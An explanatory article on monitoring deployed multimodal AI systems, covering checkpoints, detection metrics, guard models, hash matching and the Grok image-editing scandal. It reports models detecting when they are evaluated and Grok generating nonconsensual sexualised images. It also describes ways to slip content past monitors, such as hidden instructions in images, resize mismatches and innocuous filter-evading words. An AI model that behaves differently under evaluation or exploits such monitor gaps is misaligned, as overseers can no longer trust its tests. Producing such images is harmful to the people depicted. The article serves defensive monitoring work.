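# Monitoring deployed AI systems that handle images, sound and text

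## What monitoring a multimodal system means

Monitoring a deployed AI system means checking what goes into it and what comes out of it while people use it, so that the operator can catch material that is unsafe or out of the ordinary. Many deployed systems are now multimodal, which means they use more than one channel. A channel is one form in which information enters or leaves a system, such as text, an image, video, sound or an action like a click on a web page. The operator of a multimodal system has to screen photographs, voices and background noise as well as words, and some of the danger comes from how these combine.

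### One request, from photo to spoken answer

Suppose an assistant accepts photos and speech and answers aloud. A user photographs two bottles, one of bleach and one of an ammonia cleaner, and asks, "Can I mix these?" The right answer is no, because the mixture gives off toxic gas.

Products that could take this request already exist. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents* (2025) describes a voice model for developers that accepts images as well as speech. ChatGPT Voice also accepts images, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT Live, A Smarter Voice Upgrade For ChatGPT* (2026). Such a system has seven points at which someone can observe the request. Several of them appear as separate events in OpenAI's developer guide *Realtime conversations*.

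1. **The photo.** The developer's app decides which pictures to pass on and when, so a check can run before the model receives anything.
2. **The incoming sound.** The server signals when speech starts and when it stops, and the recording in between is open to inspection.
3. **The transcript of the question.** Speech-to-text software can write out the words. According to OpenAI's *Realtime* reference page, this text stays attached to the message for reference and does not go to the model.
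4. **The model's internal numbers.** Only whoever runs the model can read these.
5. **Hand-offs.** A voice model may pass hard questions to another model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API* mentions delegating reasoning and tool calls to a text model such as GPT-6 Astra, and whatever crosses that gap is one more thing to inspect.
6. **The reply.** Speech leaves the server in short pieces, with a running transcript beside it and a final event when the reply is complete.
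7. **The stored record,** if the operator keeps one.

A monitor is any automated check that examines inputs, outputs or internal signals at one of these points and can raise an alarm. It may be a simple rule or a guard model, which judges whether content complies with a written policy. A monitor does not have to stop anything. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) separates runtime verification, which observes a running program and analyses the trace it leaves, from runtime enforcement, which also controls whether an operation goes ahead.

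A blocking check is a monitor that an input or output must pass before the system proceeds. In offline review, software or people examine recorded use afterward. A blocking check on the photo of the bottles would delay every user slightly. Offline review avoids that delay, but it comes too late to help someone who has already mixed the contents.

Operators commonly want both. OpenAI's *GPT-Live* system card, which covers the models behind ChatGPT Voice since July 2026, describes checks on the reply during the conversation. If the system detects potentially unsafe content, it can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, offer support resources in text or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation. Separately, OpenAI applies the same monitoring and review that it uses for its text models, to measure how common violations are and to detect abuse. Live speech blurs the line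 between blocking and noticing, because a check that interrupts the assistant after it has said "Yes, you can" blocks only the rest of the sentence.

### How a picture or a sound becomes numbers

All of these checks work on numbers. A digital photo is a grid of dots, and each dot is three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A modest photo of 1,000 by 1,000 dots therefore contains 3 million numbers. Digital sound is a series of measurements of a sound wave. The example settings in OpenAI's developer guide use 24,000 measurements a second, each a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767 (16 bits). At that rate, a two-second spoken question contains 48,000 numbers.

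These raw numbers are a poor basis for comparison, because moving the camera a centimetre changes most of the 3 million even though the bottles are the same. A neural network therefore condenses the input into an embedding, a much shorter list of numbers (often several hundred or a few thousand). The network is trained so that similar inputs have embeddings that are close together.

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, shows how this works across two channels. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Safe Multi-Modal Learning Systems*, describe its training. One network turns pictures into embeddings, another does the same for text, and training on pairs of pictures and captions pushes the two embeddings of each pair towards high cosine similarity. For two lists a and b this quantity is

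cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a · b means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose, with embeddings of only two numbers, that the photo of the bleach bottle comes out as (3, 4) and the caption "a bottle of bleach" as (4, 3). The top of the fraction is 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. An unrelated caption at (4, −3) gives 12 − 12 = 0. The highest possible value is 1.

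A monitor can use embeddings to compare a new photo with stored examples of dangerous material, or this week's photos with last month's. Embeddings lose some detail, so a network may give two inputs nearly the same embedding even though a person would see an important difference, such as different labels on two white plastic bottles. Zhao and colleagues describe a tool called MULTIMON that searches CLIP's embeddings for such "erroneous agreement" to find systematic failures in multimodal systems.

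### Hits, misses and false alarms

Three ratios describe how well a monitor does. Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 requests in a day, 100 of them are truly unsafe, and the monitor sorts them as follows.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of unsafe cases that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are unsafe, here 80 of 278, or about 29%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. About seven in ten alarms are false despite this low rate, because harmless cases outnumber unsafe ones by 99 to 1.

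A published figure for a monitor is hard to interpret without knowing what it measures. In 2024 OpenAI gave GPT-4o, its new voice-capable model, a separate classifier that checked in real time whether the model was speaking in a voice outside the approved list. Maginative's *OpenAI Publishes GPT-4o Model Card Detailing Extensive Safety and Risk Mitigation Measures* calls the results impressive and quotes a 100% catch rate for "meaningful deviations" in OpenAI's internal evaluations. This figure is recall, the share of those deviations that the classifier caught. A classifier that cut off every reply would also score 100%, so nobody can judge the monitor without its false positive rate as well. The figure also depends on which deviations OpenAI counted as meaningful.

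An operator can have people review the 278 flagged requests in the table. But to learn that the monitor missed 20 unsafe ones, someone has to find them among the 9,722 requests it did not flag.

### Unsafe is not the same as unusual

Anomaly detection, which Zhao and colleagues define as the problem of finding patterns in data that do not conform to expected behaviour, can miss dangerous inputs and flag harmless ones. This limits its use to an operator who cannot list every danger in advance. It could miss the photo of the two bottles, because both the photo and the question are ordinary, yet a wrong answer could put someone in hospital. It may also flag a picture of a deep-sea fish taken through a cracked lens because it resembles nothing the system has processed before, though the picture harms nobody.

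In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured how many mistakes a perfect detector of unfamiliar pictures would catch in image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into categories. No such detector exists, but they could simulate one because they knew which pictures came from the familiar test set and which came from elsewhere. They ran it on 27 sets of unfamiliar pictures with two neural networks, for a total of 54 combinations.

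The perfect detector did worst on pictures altered by brightness, blur or coarser pixels, and on pictures altered deliberately to cause errors, where it missed a considerable share of the classifier's mistakes. Its median recall for mistakes was below 0.93 even in the most favourable case, pictures of things that the classifier had no category for. The mistakes it missed were on familiar pictures. One of the networks misclassified even 127 of the 50,000 images it had been trained on.

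A monitor that rejects every unusual input can also discard many correct answers. In one example, moderately brightening the images lowered a classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one. Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should score monitors on the errors they catch, and *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same measure.

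These were small collections of labelled pictures, so the 0.93 figure should not be applied to a voice assistant. The argument still applies, but for an assistant it must also distinguish wrong answers from unsafe ones. An assistant that correctly explains how to make the toxic gas to someone who wants to use it on a neighbour has made no factual error. Unfamiliar inputs are worth monitoring because a system's past performance is the weakest guide to how it will handle them, but monitoring them does not replace defining harm.

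### Why testing before release is not enough

Testing a system before release is not enough, partly because tests can miss rare failures. Suppose a voice assistant gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations would have about a 99% chance of finding no failures. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through its Voice and Dictation features, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time*. If each person had one conversation a week, the same failure rate would produce about 150 dangerous answers a week.

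Testing before release also differs from real use. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that such testing takes place mostly in controlled environments, that the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions, and that some models have detected when they were being evaluated. The report, NIST AI 800-4, comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and is the closest thing to an official overview of the field.

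The team began with 23 papers and held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal staff (33 attendees), one for outside experts (26) and one for NIST's AI Consortium (157). The reading list grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme.

Rao and colleagues define "post-deployment" as the period after a system enters at least partial operation, and "monitoring" as any type of measurement, potentially continuous, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. They limit monitoring to the system and the components that interact with it directly, which excludes wider economic and social trends. Their definition is still much broader than automated checks that raise alarms, as their six categories show. It would include a survey of users, for example. The right-hand column applies the categories to the assistant with the two bottles.

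| Category | NIST's question | For the photo-and-voice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Does it still read labels correctly after an update? |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Do replies arrive without gaps or long delays? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | Do users understand that it may misread a label? |
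| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Can someone hide instructions in a picture? |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Does the operator handle voice recordings lawfully? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | What happens when millions ask it instead of a pharmacist? |

Detecting unsafe or abnormal inputs and outputs falls mainly under functionality and security. None of the categories is specific to images or sound.

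The central finding is that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary for monitoring are still "nascent". One participant complained, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others lacked reliable records of which outputs had been right or wrong, which are needed to fill in the table of hits and misses above, and some struggled with logs scattered across many machines. These findings show what practitioners say they lack, but Rao and colleagues did not measure how well any monitor works, and their review covered papers only up to June 2025. Still, people who run monitoring have little reason to overstate how immature it is, and an operator who claims to use a proven method should expect to be asked for evidence.

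### What a text-only monitor misses

Much of the existing monitoring software was built for text. According to *Protect* (2025), guardrail systems at that time were "almost exclusively text-based", with little or no support for images or audio. In the case of the two bottles, a text-only monitor would receive just the question "Can I mix these?", which would be the same if the photo showed two tins of paint. OpenAI's example of a question for its picture-and-voice model, "what do you see?", would give the monitor even less information. Such a monitor also can't read writing inside a picture, so a user could photograph a handwritten request that it would have flagged if typed. The operator can add software that describes the picture in words, but the monitor will still miss whatever the description leaves out.

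Changes in the design of voice systems have made transcripts less useful for monitoring. According to HotHardware, the original ChatGPT Voice chained three models: one transcribed the user's speech, one wrote a reply in text and one read it aloud. The second model received only the transcript, so a monitor reading the transcript had the same evidence as the model it was monitoring. Newer voice models take in the sound directly. OpenAI advertises that they pick up tone, inflection and laughter, none of which appears in the transcript.

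Some of what a transcript leaves out is dangerous in itself. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) lists harmful sounds that are not speech, such as screams of distress or the handling of a weapon, along with imitations of real people's voices. It also describes harm that comes from combining a voice with particular content, such as sexual content in a child's voice or false information in a public figure's voice. Its test collection includes only unsafe recordings that ordinary transcript-based moderation had failed to flag, so it shows that such recordings exist but not how common they are.

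OpenAI disclosed that its product GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice in noisy surroundings, as Windows Central reported in *OpenAI's GPT-4o model emulates the user's voice in a noisy background*. The words of such a reply can be entirely acceptable, so OpenAI's classifier had to check the voice.

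## Choosing what to watch for and where to place the checks

A reviewer who reads only transcripts would not think to check whether an assistant has started speaking in the user's voice. A list of dangers written from memory is likely to have similar gaps. Working through the channels (images, sound and text) one at a time leaves fewer gaps.

### From channels to checks

The procedure has four steps.

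1. List every channel through which information enters or leaves, and every route by which users reach the system, such as an app or a website. The assistant with the two bottles has four channels: photos, incoming sound, spoken replies and text.
2. For each channel, write down the harmful content it could carry and the ways it could malfunction.
3. Go through the channels in pairs and look for harm that neither carries alone. Four channels make 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 pairs. If the assistant could also edit pictures, one entry would be a harmless photo of a stranger combined with a request to undress her.
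4. Give each entry a check, a position and an action. An entry for which no check exists stays on the list as a known gap.

For the malfunctions in step 2, an operator can borrow from engineers who build monitors for cars, drones and surgical robots. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) sorts the threats by cause. A model can make mistakes on familiar input. The input can also contain an object for which the model has no category, or a familiar object in an unfamiliar form, such as pedestrians in winter coats when the model was trained on summer pictures. Faulty sensors and bad weather degrade the picture, and some people alter inputs on purpose. The assistant could face similar problems, such as a bleach bottle in new packaging or a smeared lens.

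Turning a danger into a check is harder with a camera than with simpler sensors. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that must not collide with a human. Its monitor can compare the braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, which a laser measures directly. No comparable rule works on the raw pixels of a photo, because a single pixel doesn't show whether it belongs to a pedestrian or a car. The monitor therefore has to work with the model that interprets the picture, through its inputs, internal signals or outputs. Ferreira and colleagues also suggest using hazard analysis to identify which of a model's errors matter, which they say nobody has yet explored for this kind of monitoring. The assistant, for example, should have a separate check for misread bleach labels, because that error can cause an emergency, while misreading a shampoo label is only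 a nuisance.

A first version of the plan for the photo-and-voice assistant might look like this.

| What to watch | What could go wrong | Check | Position | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | It shows known child abuse material | Comparison with fingerprints of prohibited files | Before the model | Block and report |
| Photo | It is too dark or blurred to read | Measurement of brightness and blur | Before the model | Ask for another photo |
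| Writing in the photo | It contains hidden instructions to the assistant | Text reader and guard model | Before the model | Reject the photo |
| Background sound | Someone is screaming | Sound classifier | Alongside the model | Offer emergency help |
| Photo and question | Two ordinary products are dangerous together | Guard model that receives both | Alongside the model | Require a warning in the reply |
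| Text for the second model | It leaves out what the photo showed | Comparison with the photo | Before the hand-off | Send the photo too |
| Spoken reply | The voice imitates the user | Voice comparison | During generation | Cut off the reply |
| Photo and reply | The reply calls bleach vinegar | Second, independent reading of the label | Before delivery | Withhold the reply |
| Photo and editing request, if the operator adds editing | The edit undresses a real person | Guard model that receives photo, request and finished picture | Before the model and before delivery | Refuse, or discard the picture |
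| All traffic | Labels are misread more often after an update | People review a sample | Offline | Restore the old version |

*Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes a Renault car-factory model that judges photographs of welds on rear axles. The team identified brightness and blur as the conditions that most affected the model's performance. They varied both in test pictures to find the range in which the model still did well, then wrote simple rules that raise an alarm when a picture falls outside that range.

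LNE, a French testing body, tested these rules on 11,000 images. Recall ranged from 0.90 for vertical motion blur to 1.0 for excessive brightness, but precision was only 0.68 to 0.79, so between a fifth and a third of the alarms were false. LNE counted an alarm as correct if the picture was noticeably degraded, whether or not the model had misjudged the weld, so the scores do not measure how many wrong verdicts the rules would catch. For the assistant, a false alarm means the user has to take a second photo, which is tolerable, but the same precision would be much harder to accept in a check that reports people to the police.

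### Five positions compared

The same check can do different work depending on where it sits.

| Position | What the check can see | Delay for the user | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | The photo, sound and question, but no reply | The full time of the check | Any processing of a bad input |
| On internal signals | How the model represents the input | Small for a simple check, larger if it reads many layers | The reply, if the alarm comes early |
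| During generation | The input and the reply so far | Little, if the check keeps pace | The rest of the reply |
| Before delivery | The input and the complete reply | The wait for the complete reply, plus the check | The user receiving the reply |
| Offline | Whole conversations, many users, later complaints | None | Repetition |

An operator can avoid some of the delay by running an input check beside the model and holding back the reply until both have finished. The added delay is then

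added delay = max(0, check time − model time)

Suppose the model needs 800 milliseconds to produce its first sound and the photo check takes 300. Running the check first makes the user wait 1,100 milliseconds, while running both at once keeps the wait at 800. A check that took 1,000 milliseconds would add 200 to the wait even if it ran alongside the model. But when both run at once, the model processes every input, including those the check then rejects. That is acceptable if the problem is a blurred label, but not if the model can act on a hidden instruction before the check finishes.

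Checking a whole spoken answer before playing it causes a long delay. If the server generates sound at twice playback speed, a ten-second answer takes five seconds to generate, and a user who hears nothing for that long may assume the assistant has crashed. Checking the answer in one-second pieces cuts the initial wait to half a second plus the time for the check, but the monitor must then assess the beginning of a sentence without the rest of it.

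A developer who rents a model usually can't use its internal signals. Ferreira and colleagues say these signals contain information that neither the input nor the output reveals, but results vary with the data and with the layer of the network the monitor reads, and researchers have not agreed on which layer to choose. Reading the model's stated confidence in its output is simpler, but neural networks are often confident when they are wrong. Ferreira and colleagues also warn that experimental results in this field conflict, and that an earlier study of theirs got unsatisfactory results from several methods that did well in the original papers. Nobody can yet rank the possible positions for a monitor by how many errors it would catch in each.

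How quickly an error does harm is a better guide to where to place a check. Kaakai and Raffi want monitors to cover the recent past and near future as well as the present, because in their industrial experience one wrong output rarely causes an accident by itself. Engineers design such systems so that no single failure can cause one. But if an assistant says bleach and ammonia are safe to mix, the only backup is the user's own caution. When one reply can injure someone, the check has to run before or during the reply. Offline review is enough for problems that build up slowly, such as a decline in how well the assistant reads labels.

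### Giving the monitor what the model receives

Kaakai and Raffi describe a design in which the monitor receives the product's own inputs and outputs. This is easy to get wrong because software usually alters a photo or recording before it reaches the model. If the monitor's copy is altered differently, the monitor approves an input that differs from the one the model processes.

Resizing can hide content from the monitor whether its copy of an image is smaller or larger than the model's. Suppose a photo measures 4,000 by 3,000 pixels and shows a bottle with a warning in letters 40 pixels high. If the model receives the photo at half its width and height, the letters are 20 pixels high and legible. If the monitor shrinks it to a tenth to save time, they are 4 pixels high and illegible. Content can also be hidden when the monitor examines the full photo and the model receives the small one.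 A crude resizer that keeps every tenth pixel in each direction keeps only 1% of the pixels. Someone who alters just those pixels can write a message that fills the model's copy but looks like faint speckle in the monitor's.

If a model and its monitor each sample one video frame a second, but half a second apart, the monitor never checks any frame that the model receives. A monitor that uses transcripts can also check different input from the model's when the model processes audio directly. If the speech-to-text software writes "can" where the user said "can't", the monitor checks a different question from the one the model received.

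A monitor should receive at least the same input as the model. This means copying the data after the last alteration, immediately before it enters the model, and including any earlier turns of the conversation that the model receives, since a question may refer to a photo from a previous turn. Some checks also need the original file, because its fingerprint may no longer match after resizing.

Ferreira and colleagues point out that two networks trained on the same data may learn different features, so a monitor and the model it checks may interpret the same input differently. This difference can help meet Kaakai and Raffi's requirement that the monitor and the model not share a cause of failure. If the monitor were a second copy of the model, it would probably misread the same labels.

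### Grok's image editing, winter 2025–26

In the last days of 2025, users of the social media platform X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in other users' photos. Most of the photos and some of the requests were ordinary. The harm came from combining the two, and it was obvious in the finished picture.

This ability arrived in stages, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). Grok's public account on X gained image generation in March 2025 and editing about a month later. In July a new model, Grok Imagine, was better at preserving a person's face. On 23 and 24 December xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. Each change gave the operator a reason to review the list of combinations again.

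Estimates of the scale come from outside the company. The New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand and estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

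The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million of 4.6 million images. Its estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 cases in the sample. Each sampled image represents 230, so with sampling error alone the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The Center's definition included swimwear and did not depend on consent, so neither estimate is a count of illegal images. The Canadian commissioner took no position on the exact volume but concluded that Grok had produced such material, which the companies did not deny.

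X's first restriction, on 8 January, limited image creation by the Grok account to paying users, which reduced the number of images but did not check any of them. About a week later, X said that nobody could use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website. The account, app and website all used the same image model, so a check at the model could have covered all three.

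Reuters later found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to Tabahriti's *L'autorité britannique de régulation des médias affirme que des inquiétudes persistent* (October 2026). By then xAI, now called SpaceXAI, had also stopped UK users from making pornography with Grok's image tools.

Less is certain about why the original safeguards failed. X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that "adversarial users" got around them with innocuous words such as "paint" and "floss". This can't be the whole explanation, since Conger and colleagues report that many users openly asked Grok to remove clothing and that it posted the results. "Floss" could have worked because a filter read only the request, or because the check on the finished picture was missing or lenient. In the commentary *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s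 Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) argues that the company removed guardrails or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, as well as allegations from a lawsuit. These are grounds for suspicion, but they don't establish which checks existed or why.

The weakness of offline measurement is better documented. When the Canadian commissioner asked how many harmful images Grok had produced, X could give only the number of posts it had removed after reports from users in Canada, which was 126. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a breakdown for the separate app and website.

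Canada's commissioner is further along than the other regulators. In June 2026 he found that the companies had no valid consent to use people's images in this way and that their response had been insufficient. He acknowledged that they had since added safeguards, but said they had not shown that these worked. Mondaq's *What The OPC’s Grok Decision Means For Your Organization* reports that xAI finished its privacy assessment of Grok Imagine in March 2026, eight months after the launch. The companies disputed the findings and argued that users are primarily responsible for what they generate. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that they refused to suspend the image generator. They did promise quarterly reports and outside audits, but the commissioner has no power to make them do more.

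Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X over Grok deepfakes in January 2026. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) lists the duties at issue, which include updating the risk assessment before any significant change to the service. As of its October update, Ofcom had gathered its evidence but not yet decided whether X had broken the law. The European Commission is investigating whether X should have submitted a risk assessment before adding Grok's functions, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). That case was still undecided in early December, when Vergnolle wrote that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok.

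## Screening images and video

The cheapest way to screen images recognises only pictures that are already on a list, so it misses newly generated ones, such as those Grok made of undressed strangers at users' request. Trained classifiers cost more to run and can classify new pictures, but only into a few fixed categories. Guard models cost the most and can apply a policy written in ordinary language. An operator with millions of images to screen will usually run the cheaper checks on all of them and use a guard model where the results are inconclusive.

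### Matching known files

Hash matching compares a compact fingerprint of a file with the fingerprints of known prohibited files. Its best-known use is detecting child abuse material, where it lets an operator keep the fingerprints without keeping the images. A perceptual fingerprint records only the rough pattern of light and dark, so it still matches after small edits. The fingerprints used to verify downloads would miss these edited copies, because they change completely if a single pixel changes.

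One simple method shrinks the picture to a grey grid, nine dots wide and eight high, and records whether each dot's right-hand neighbour is brighter (1) or not (0). Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give 64 bits. Suppose four neighbouring dots have brightness values of 50, 80, 60 and 90, which gives the bits 1, 0, 1. If someone brightens the picture and saves it at lower quality, the values might become 71, 99, 82 and 108, but the bits are still 1, 0, 1. In a mirror image, the values are 90, 60, 80 and 50, so all three bits flip. A tight crop also defeats this method, because it shifts the grid.

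The monitor counts the bits that differ and reports a match if there are few enough, say at most 10 of 64. If bits were random, an unrelated picture would match a given entry about once in 100 million comparisons, so with a list of a million entries, about one unrelated picture in 100 would match something. Longer fingerprints make these false matches far rarer, and PDQ, an open-source method from Meta, uses 256 bits.

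The check reports whether it found a match and, if so, which entry matched. It takes a few thousandths of a second on an ordinary processor. It misses anything that is not on the list, including every picture an image generator has just made.

A wrong entry on the list does damage too, because the software repeats the mistake every time someone posts the picture. In 2022 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, examined a cartoon about police violence in Colombia that Meta had wrongly added to its list of prohibited images. Of the 215 people who appealed against the resulting removals, 98% won. Meta still left the cartoon on the list until the case reached the Board.

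### Trained image classifiers

An image classifier condenses a picture into an embedding, then uses the embedding to compute a score for each of its categories, such as 0.93 for nudity. The operator decides how high a score must be to raise an alarm. Classifying a picture typically takes a few hundredths of a second or less on a graphics card, so a classifier can check every upload.

To compare classifiers, researchers often use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

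F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is usually given on a scale from 0 to 100. The monitor in the first table of hits and misses, with 80% recall and 29% precision, has an F1 of 42.

Yang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions*, tested three ready-made classifiers on UnsafeBench, a public collection of about 10,000 real and AI-generated images under 11 policies, from hate to spam. All three (NudeNet, NSFW Detector and SD Filter) detect only sexual content, so they were no use for the other ten policies. On sexual images they scored 62, 74 and 79. GPT-4o, with all the policies in its prompt, also scored 79. A small classifier may therefore be enough for an operator screening for one category that rarely changes.

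A new policy is a bigger problem, because somebody has to collect examples and retrain the classifier. With 16 training images per policy, two classifiers built on CLIP scored 51 and 53 across all 11 policies, and one of them scored 6 on hate. Writing the policies into GPT-4o's prompt avoids retraining but scored only slightly higher, at 58.

Yang and colleagues got better results by giving the model a precedent. Their system stores past decisions, each with the picture, a caption, the policy, the verdict and the reasons for it. For a new picture, it finds the stored one with the most similar embedding and adds the policy and reasons from that case to the prompt. This raised GPT-4o's overall score from 58 to 73. The score for illegal activity rose from 46 to 83, while the score for sexual content fell by two points. The team was testing its own method, but the results suggest that worked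 examples can help a model apply a policy better than definitions alone.

### Guard models that read a policy

A guard model receives the content together with the policy and answers in words. Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, write this as

f(x | G) = (y, c, e)

where x is the input (any mix of text, images, video and sound), G the policy, y the label "safe" or "unsafe", c the categories violated and e an explanation. For the two bottles, the label could be "unsafe", the category "physical danger" and the explanation that the user proposes to mix bleach with ammonia.

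The team gathered more than 210,000 labelled examples and had larger models write an explanation for each label. It then trained two versions of an open model, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to produce all three outputs. In the team's own tests on three image collections, the smaller OmniGuard averaged an F1 of 75.2 and the larger 74.9, although the 75.2 is attributed to the larger in the paper's text. Qwen3-VL-235B, a general model with 235 billion parameters, also scored 75.2, and GPT-4o scored 66.3.

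Llama Guard 3 Vision scored zero because it classified every picture as safe. Meta designed this guard model for conversations about pictures, but the test contained only pictures. Its average accuracy was still 64.2%, because most of the test pictures were harmless.

This failure makes it possible to work out more about the other models. On UnsafeBench, Llama Guard 3 Vision was right 61.9% of the time without flagging anything, so 38.1% of those test images must be unsafe. For any other model, let w be the share of wrong verdicts. The share of all images that the model correctly flags is then

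correctly flagged = F1 × w / (2 × (1 − F1))

OmniGuard-3B had an F1 of 0.723 and an accuracy of 0.811, so w, the share of wrong verdicts, is 0.189, and the share of images that were harmful and flagged is 0.247. Harmful images made up 0.381 of the total, so recall was 0.247/0.381, or 65%. The model missed the other 0.134. Subtracting that from 0.189 leaves 0.055 for false alarms, which is 9% of the harmless images. The last two columns of the table come from the same calculation.

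| Model | F1 on UnsafeBench | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard-3B | 72.3 | 81.1% | 65% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.4 | 80.9% | 73% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 55.2 | 74.7% | 41% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.7 | 40.1% | 99% | 96% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.0 | 61.9% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B have almost the same F1, but GPT-4o missed more than half of the unsafe pictures, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B flagged nearly everything. An operator comparing monitors by F1 alone would miss this difference. At OmniGuard-3B's false-alarm rate, a service with a million harmless photos a day would get about 90,000 false alarms, though everyday photos are probably easier to judge than test images.

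*GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model, available with 3 billion or 7 billion parameters, that judges both the user's request and the assistant's answer. The model writes out its reasoning before giving the two verdicts. The team trained it on 181,000 samples in two stages. In the supervised stage, it learned to imitate reasoning written by larger models. For the reinforcement stage, the team ran the model eight times on each sample and kept the samples it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

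In this second stage, the model earns half a point for each correct verdict. If both are correct, it loses up to 0.4 points for writing more than 250 tokens (word fragments). An answer with two correct verdicts and 500 tokens earns 1 − 0.4 × tanh(1), or about 0.70. A short answer with one wrong verdict earns 0.5, so brevity never makes up for a wrong verdict. The average output of the 7-billion-parameter version fell from 280 to 177 tokens, and its F1 rose by about a point.

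The main result for images, which again comes from the developers, is an average F1 of 92.4, compared with 76.1 for their earlier model, GuardReasoner-VL. But this average gives large test sets more weight, and two sets that pair pictures with text supply 11,031 of its 14,638 examples. On the three sets that contain only pictures, the new model scored between 71 and 82. Its weighted average on those three was 78.2, compared with 75.6 for the earlier model, which reduces its lead from 16.3 points to 2.6.

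The team also trained on data from several of the collections used for testing. One of them, SPA-VL, is the largest of the five image test sets, and the model scored 99.6 on it. The other picture-and-text set, HoliSafe, is not among the training sources, and the new model still led on it by 93 to 74. The improvement on pictures with text is therefore probably real, but it is little evidence of how well the model screens photos that arrive without a question.

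### Risks that are missing from the list

Policy writers cannot list every danger in advance. In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model to detect when content fits none of its categories and to propose a new one. They labelled 87,000 texts, pictures and combinations of the two under 11 categories with 28 subcategories, then randomly deleted categories from the list during training. If "animal abuse" has been deleted, for example, the model should answer that a picture of someone beating a dog fits no listed category and suggest a name for a new one. The reward is higher when the suggested name is closer in meaning to a set of synonyms for the deleted category.

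To test the result, the team removed half the categories and ran the model on seven sets of examples. The 7-billion-parameter version recognised examples from the missing categories with an F1 of 57 to 68. GPT-4o-mini reached 32 to 57 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 15 to 43, because both tended to force cases into a category that was still listed. Average scores for naming the missing category were much lower, between 6 and 33 out of 100.

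Every example in this test was unsafe, so the test does not show whether ProGuard would notice a new kind of harm among ordinary photos. Many of the "missing" dangers had also appeared in ProGuard's training under their usual names. For now, ProGuard could sort flagged cases into an "other" category, which a person would then have to read.

All these scores come from the teams that built the models, and scores from different papers do not agree. On pictures from the LlavaGuard test set, Llama Guard 4 has an F1 of 3.9 in the GuardReasoner-Omni paper and 55.0 in the ProGuard paper. The two teams may have used different prompts or calculated F1 differently. Operators choosing between guard models should run them all on the same pictures, preferably their own.

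### What written reasoning adds, and what it costs

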